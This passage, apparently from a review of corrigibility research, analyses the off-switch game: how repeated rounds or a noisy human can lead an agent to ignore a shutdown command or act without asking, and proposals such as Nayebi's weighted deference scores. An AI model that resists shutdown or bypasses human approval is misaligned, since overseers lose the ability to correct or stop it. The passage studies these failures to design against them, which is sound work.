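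These results concern the best joint strategy in a single round. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. They also caution that the payoffs may not capture everything the human wants, so she may not prefer the strategy with the highest payoff.

### Long tasks and repeated proposals

An exact agent may also decline to ask because the interruptions add up. Suppose a household task has 100 steps, each with an independent 0.5% chance of losing 4. A perfect answer about one step is worth 0.02. If each interruption loses 0.05, asking lowers the expected value by 0.03 per step, or 3 over the whole task, so the agent never asks. The chance that at least one step goes wrong is still about 39%.

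The agent could ask once about the whole plan. That would take less of the person's time, but long plans are harder to judge, and an agent that expects the person to make more mistakes has less reason to defer. Asking about one small step at a time makes each answer more reliable but interrupts the person more often.

Repetition can also give the agent a reason to ignore a shutdown command. Suppose an off-switch game lasts 100 rounds and the human can reply only "go ahead" or "shut down". The agent proposes one action in the first round, and the human replies "shut down". A second action is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 in every round. If the agent shuts down, it earns 0. If it stays on and proposes the second action, it has a 50% chance of earning 99 over the remaining rounds, for an expected value of 49.5.

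The agent therefore stays on, but it doesn't take the action she rejected. This is still disobedience, though it is less dangerous than carrying out a vetoed action. The problem arises partly because she has only two replies, so she can reject a proposal only by saying "shut down". If she could also say "wait", a rational human would say "shut down" only when nothing the agent might do later was worthwhile, and the agent would have no reason to disobey.

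### Why uncertainty can't guarantee deference

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that uncertainty about human preferences is a weak foundation for deference even in the one-round game. His first objection concerns misleading signals. Suppose an agent, Rob, thinks a hotel booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to Alice, with all values equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40. If Alice's reply is always right, deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her reply is wrong with probability ε, deferring is worth

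0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

If ε is above about 1.2%, Rob books without asking. At 2%, he would still think the hotel worth 2.8 on average after hearing Alice say no. Listening to her and then deciding for himself couldn't make Rob worse off, but deferring means accepting her answer, which lowers his expected utility.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already shown that an agent can lose its incentive to defer to a person who makes mistakes. Neth argues that whether it defers then depends on its prior, because for any positive error rate, a sufficiently confident prior will make the agent bypass the person. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying the right reward function, but they would now have to specify the right prior, which may be just as hard.

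The second objection applies directly to approximate inference. I. J. Good's 1967 proof that free information never lowers expected utility assumes the agent is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Neth argues that if the agent gives any probability to updating in some other way, there are decisions in which it should refuse free information. Real agents can at best approximate the rule, and a capable one would know this. For example, an agent that knows it overreacts to weak evidence might do better not to look at that evidence.

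Here the agent may avoid a question because it correctly distrusts what it will do with the answer, which is a different problem from an overconfident posterior. Neth shows that such decisions exist but not how common they are. He adds that designers might want agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes or use imprecise probabilities, and that these agents can also have reason to refuse free information.

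Neth concludes that a proof of deference must either rely on strong assumptions that real agents may not satisfy or use weak ones that apply widely but guarantee little. He allows that agents might defer in most cases, but argues that a single failure could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible.

### Making deference a separate goal

A designer could instead reward deference directly, so that deference doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs about the task. Carey argues for agents that follow shutdown commands as long as one small, verified module works, even if the prior or the reward model is wrong.

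Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives a detailed proposal. The agent adds up five scores, each with its own weight:

1. deference, which is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off
2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding side effects, especially irreversible ones
5. performing the task, with a score between −B and B

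The weights α₁ to α₅ fall from the first score to the last, with gaps large enough that the task can't outweigh safety. One of the conditions is

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

Waiting instead of acting raises the deference score by 2. It could lower the truthfulness score by at most 2, the side-effect score by at most 1 and the task score by at most 2B. The condition ensures that the agent waits even if all three losses are that large. With B = 10 and weights of 42, 41 and 1 for truthfulness, side effects and the task, the weight on deference has to exceed 72.5. An agent that was wrongly certain its action had the highest possible value would still wait, so overconfidence about the task no longer gives it a reason to bypass the person.

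But the agent waits before every action, so the person has to answer every request. Nayebi shows that an agent can be fully correctable and still do harm on average. To rule this out, he assumes that the person stops every action that looks worse than shutdown given what she knows, and that immediate shutdown isn't itself harmful. The user who approves 80% of requests without reading them doesn't meet the first assumption, and constant requests would probably make her less attentive.

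Approximation is still a problem because the agent has to learn the five scores. Nayebi bounds the probability of a violation by a multiple of the learning and planning errors. His abstract refers to mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error in any situation. A low average error doesn't guarantee such a limit, since a network can be accurate for typical users and badly wrong for unusual ones.

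As printed, the guarantee for tasks with several steps covers only agents that give very little weight to later rewards. The theorem requires three safety margins to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor (the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now) and M is α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. One margin can't be larger than α₄, which is less than M/4, so γ has to be below 1/9. The guarantee that the person benefits over several steps also requires the task score to be at its maximum whenever the agent behaves safely.

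Nayebi presents the framework as a guide to what designers should estimate, not as a ready solution for current language models. He also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary tampered-with agent will ever violate these rules, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

Two other proposals separate deference from the task. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) modifies a given goal so that the agent accepts updates to it. This works for any starting goal, whereas the off-switch result applies only to an agent that already tries to maximize a human's utility. In follow-up work, Benavoli and colleagues have the human send a shutdown command along with her preferences, and require her preferences about shutdown to be independent of those about the task.

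### Changing only the inference method

Researchers can test whether an approximation caused a failure to ask or defer by running two agents on the same small problem, one with exact inference and one with the approximation. Both agents would have the same prior, response model, evidence and penalty for asking. For each case, the researchers would record both agents' decisions and the expected value of each decision under the exact posterior.

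| Exact posterior | Approximation | What the comparison indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Asks or defers | Acts | The approximation caused the failure |
| Acts | Acts | The approximation made no difference to this decision |
| Acts | Asks or defers | The approximation made the agent more cautious than its model justifies |

Comparing decisions matters because the same error in the posterior can be serious or harmless. With the noisy human, halving the standard deviation changes the agent's decision if the exact value is 2 but not if it is 1, because at 1 an agent with the exact posterior would also have bypassed her.

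If both agents act without asking, a second run can show whether the assumed response model caused this. The researchers would keep inference exact and replace that model with the one that generated the answers. For the user who approves without reading, the exact agent acts without asking under the assumed model but asks under the correct one. If asking lowers the result by 0.1, using the wrong model lowers the expected result by about 1.34, and the approximation adds nothing to that loss.

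If the exact agent still acts under the correct model, the evidence may already justify acting, or the game may reward acting, as in the file-deletion example. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by varying the penalty for asking, the number of rounds and what each side can observe. They should also check that the agent's expected belief after a question matches its current belief, since a riggable learning rule would fail that test.

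In repeated tasks, the two agents will collect different evidence, so each method should also make decisions from the other's data, as in Phan and colleagues' bandit experiments. The flight task with 624 possible users would be a good place to start, because its exact posterior is easy to compute and researchers would only need to add a question the assistant could ask and a penalty for asking it.
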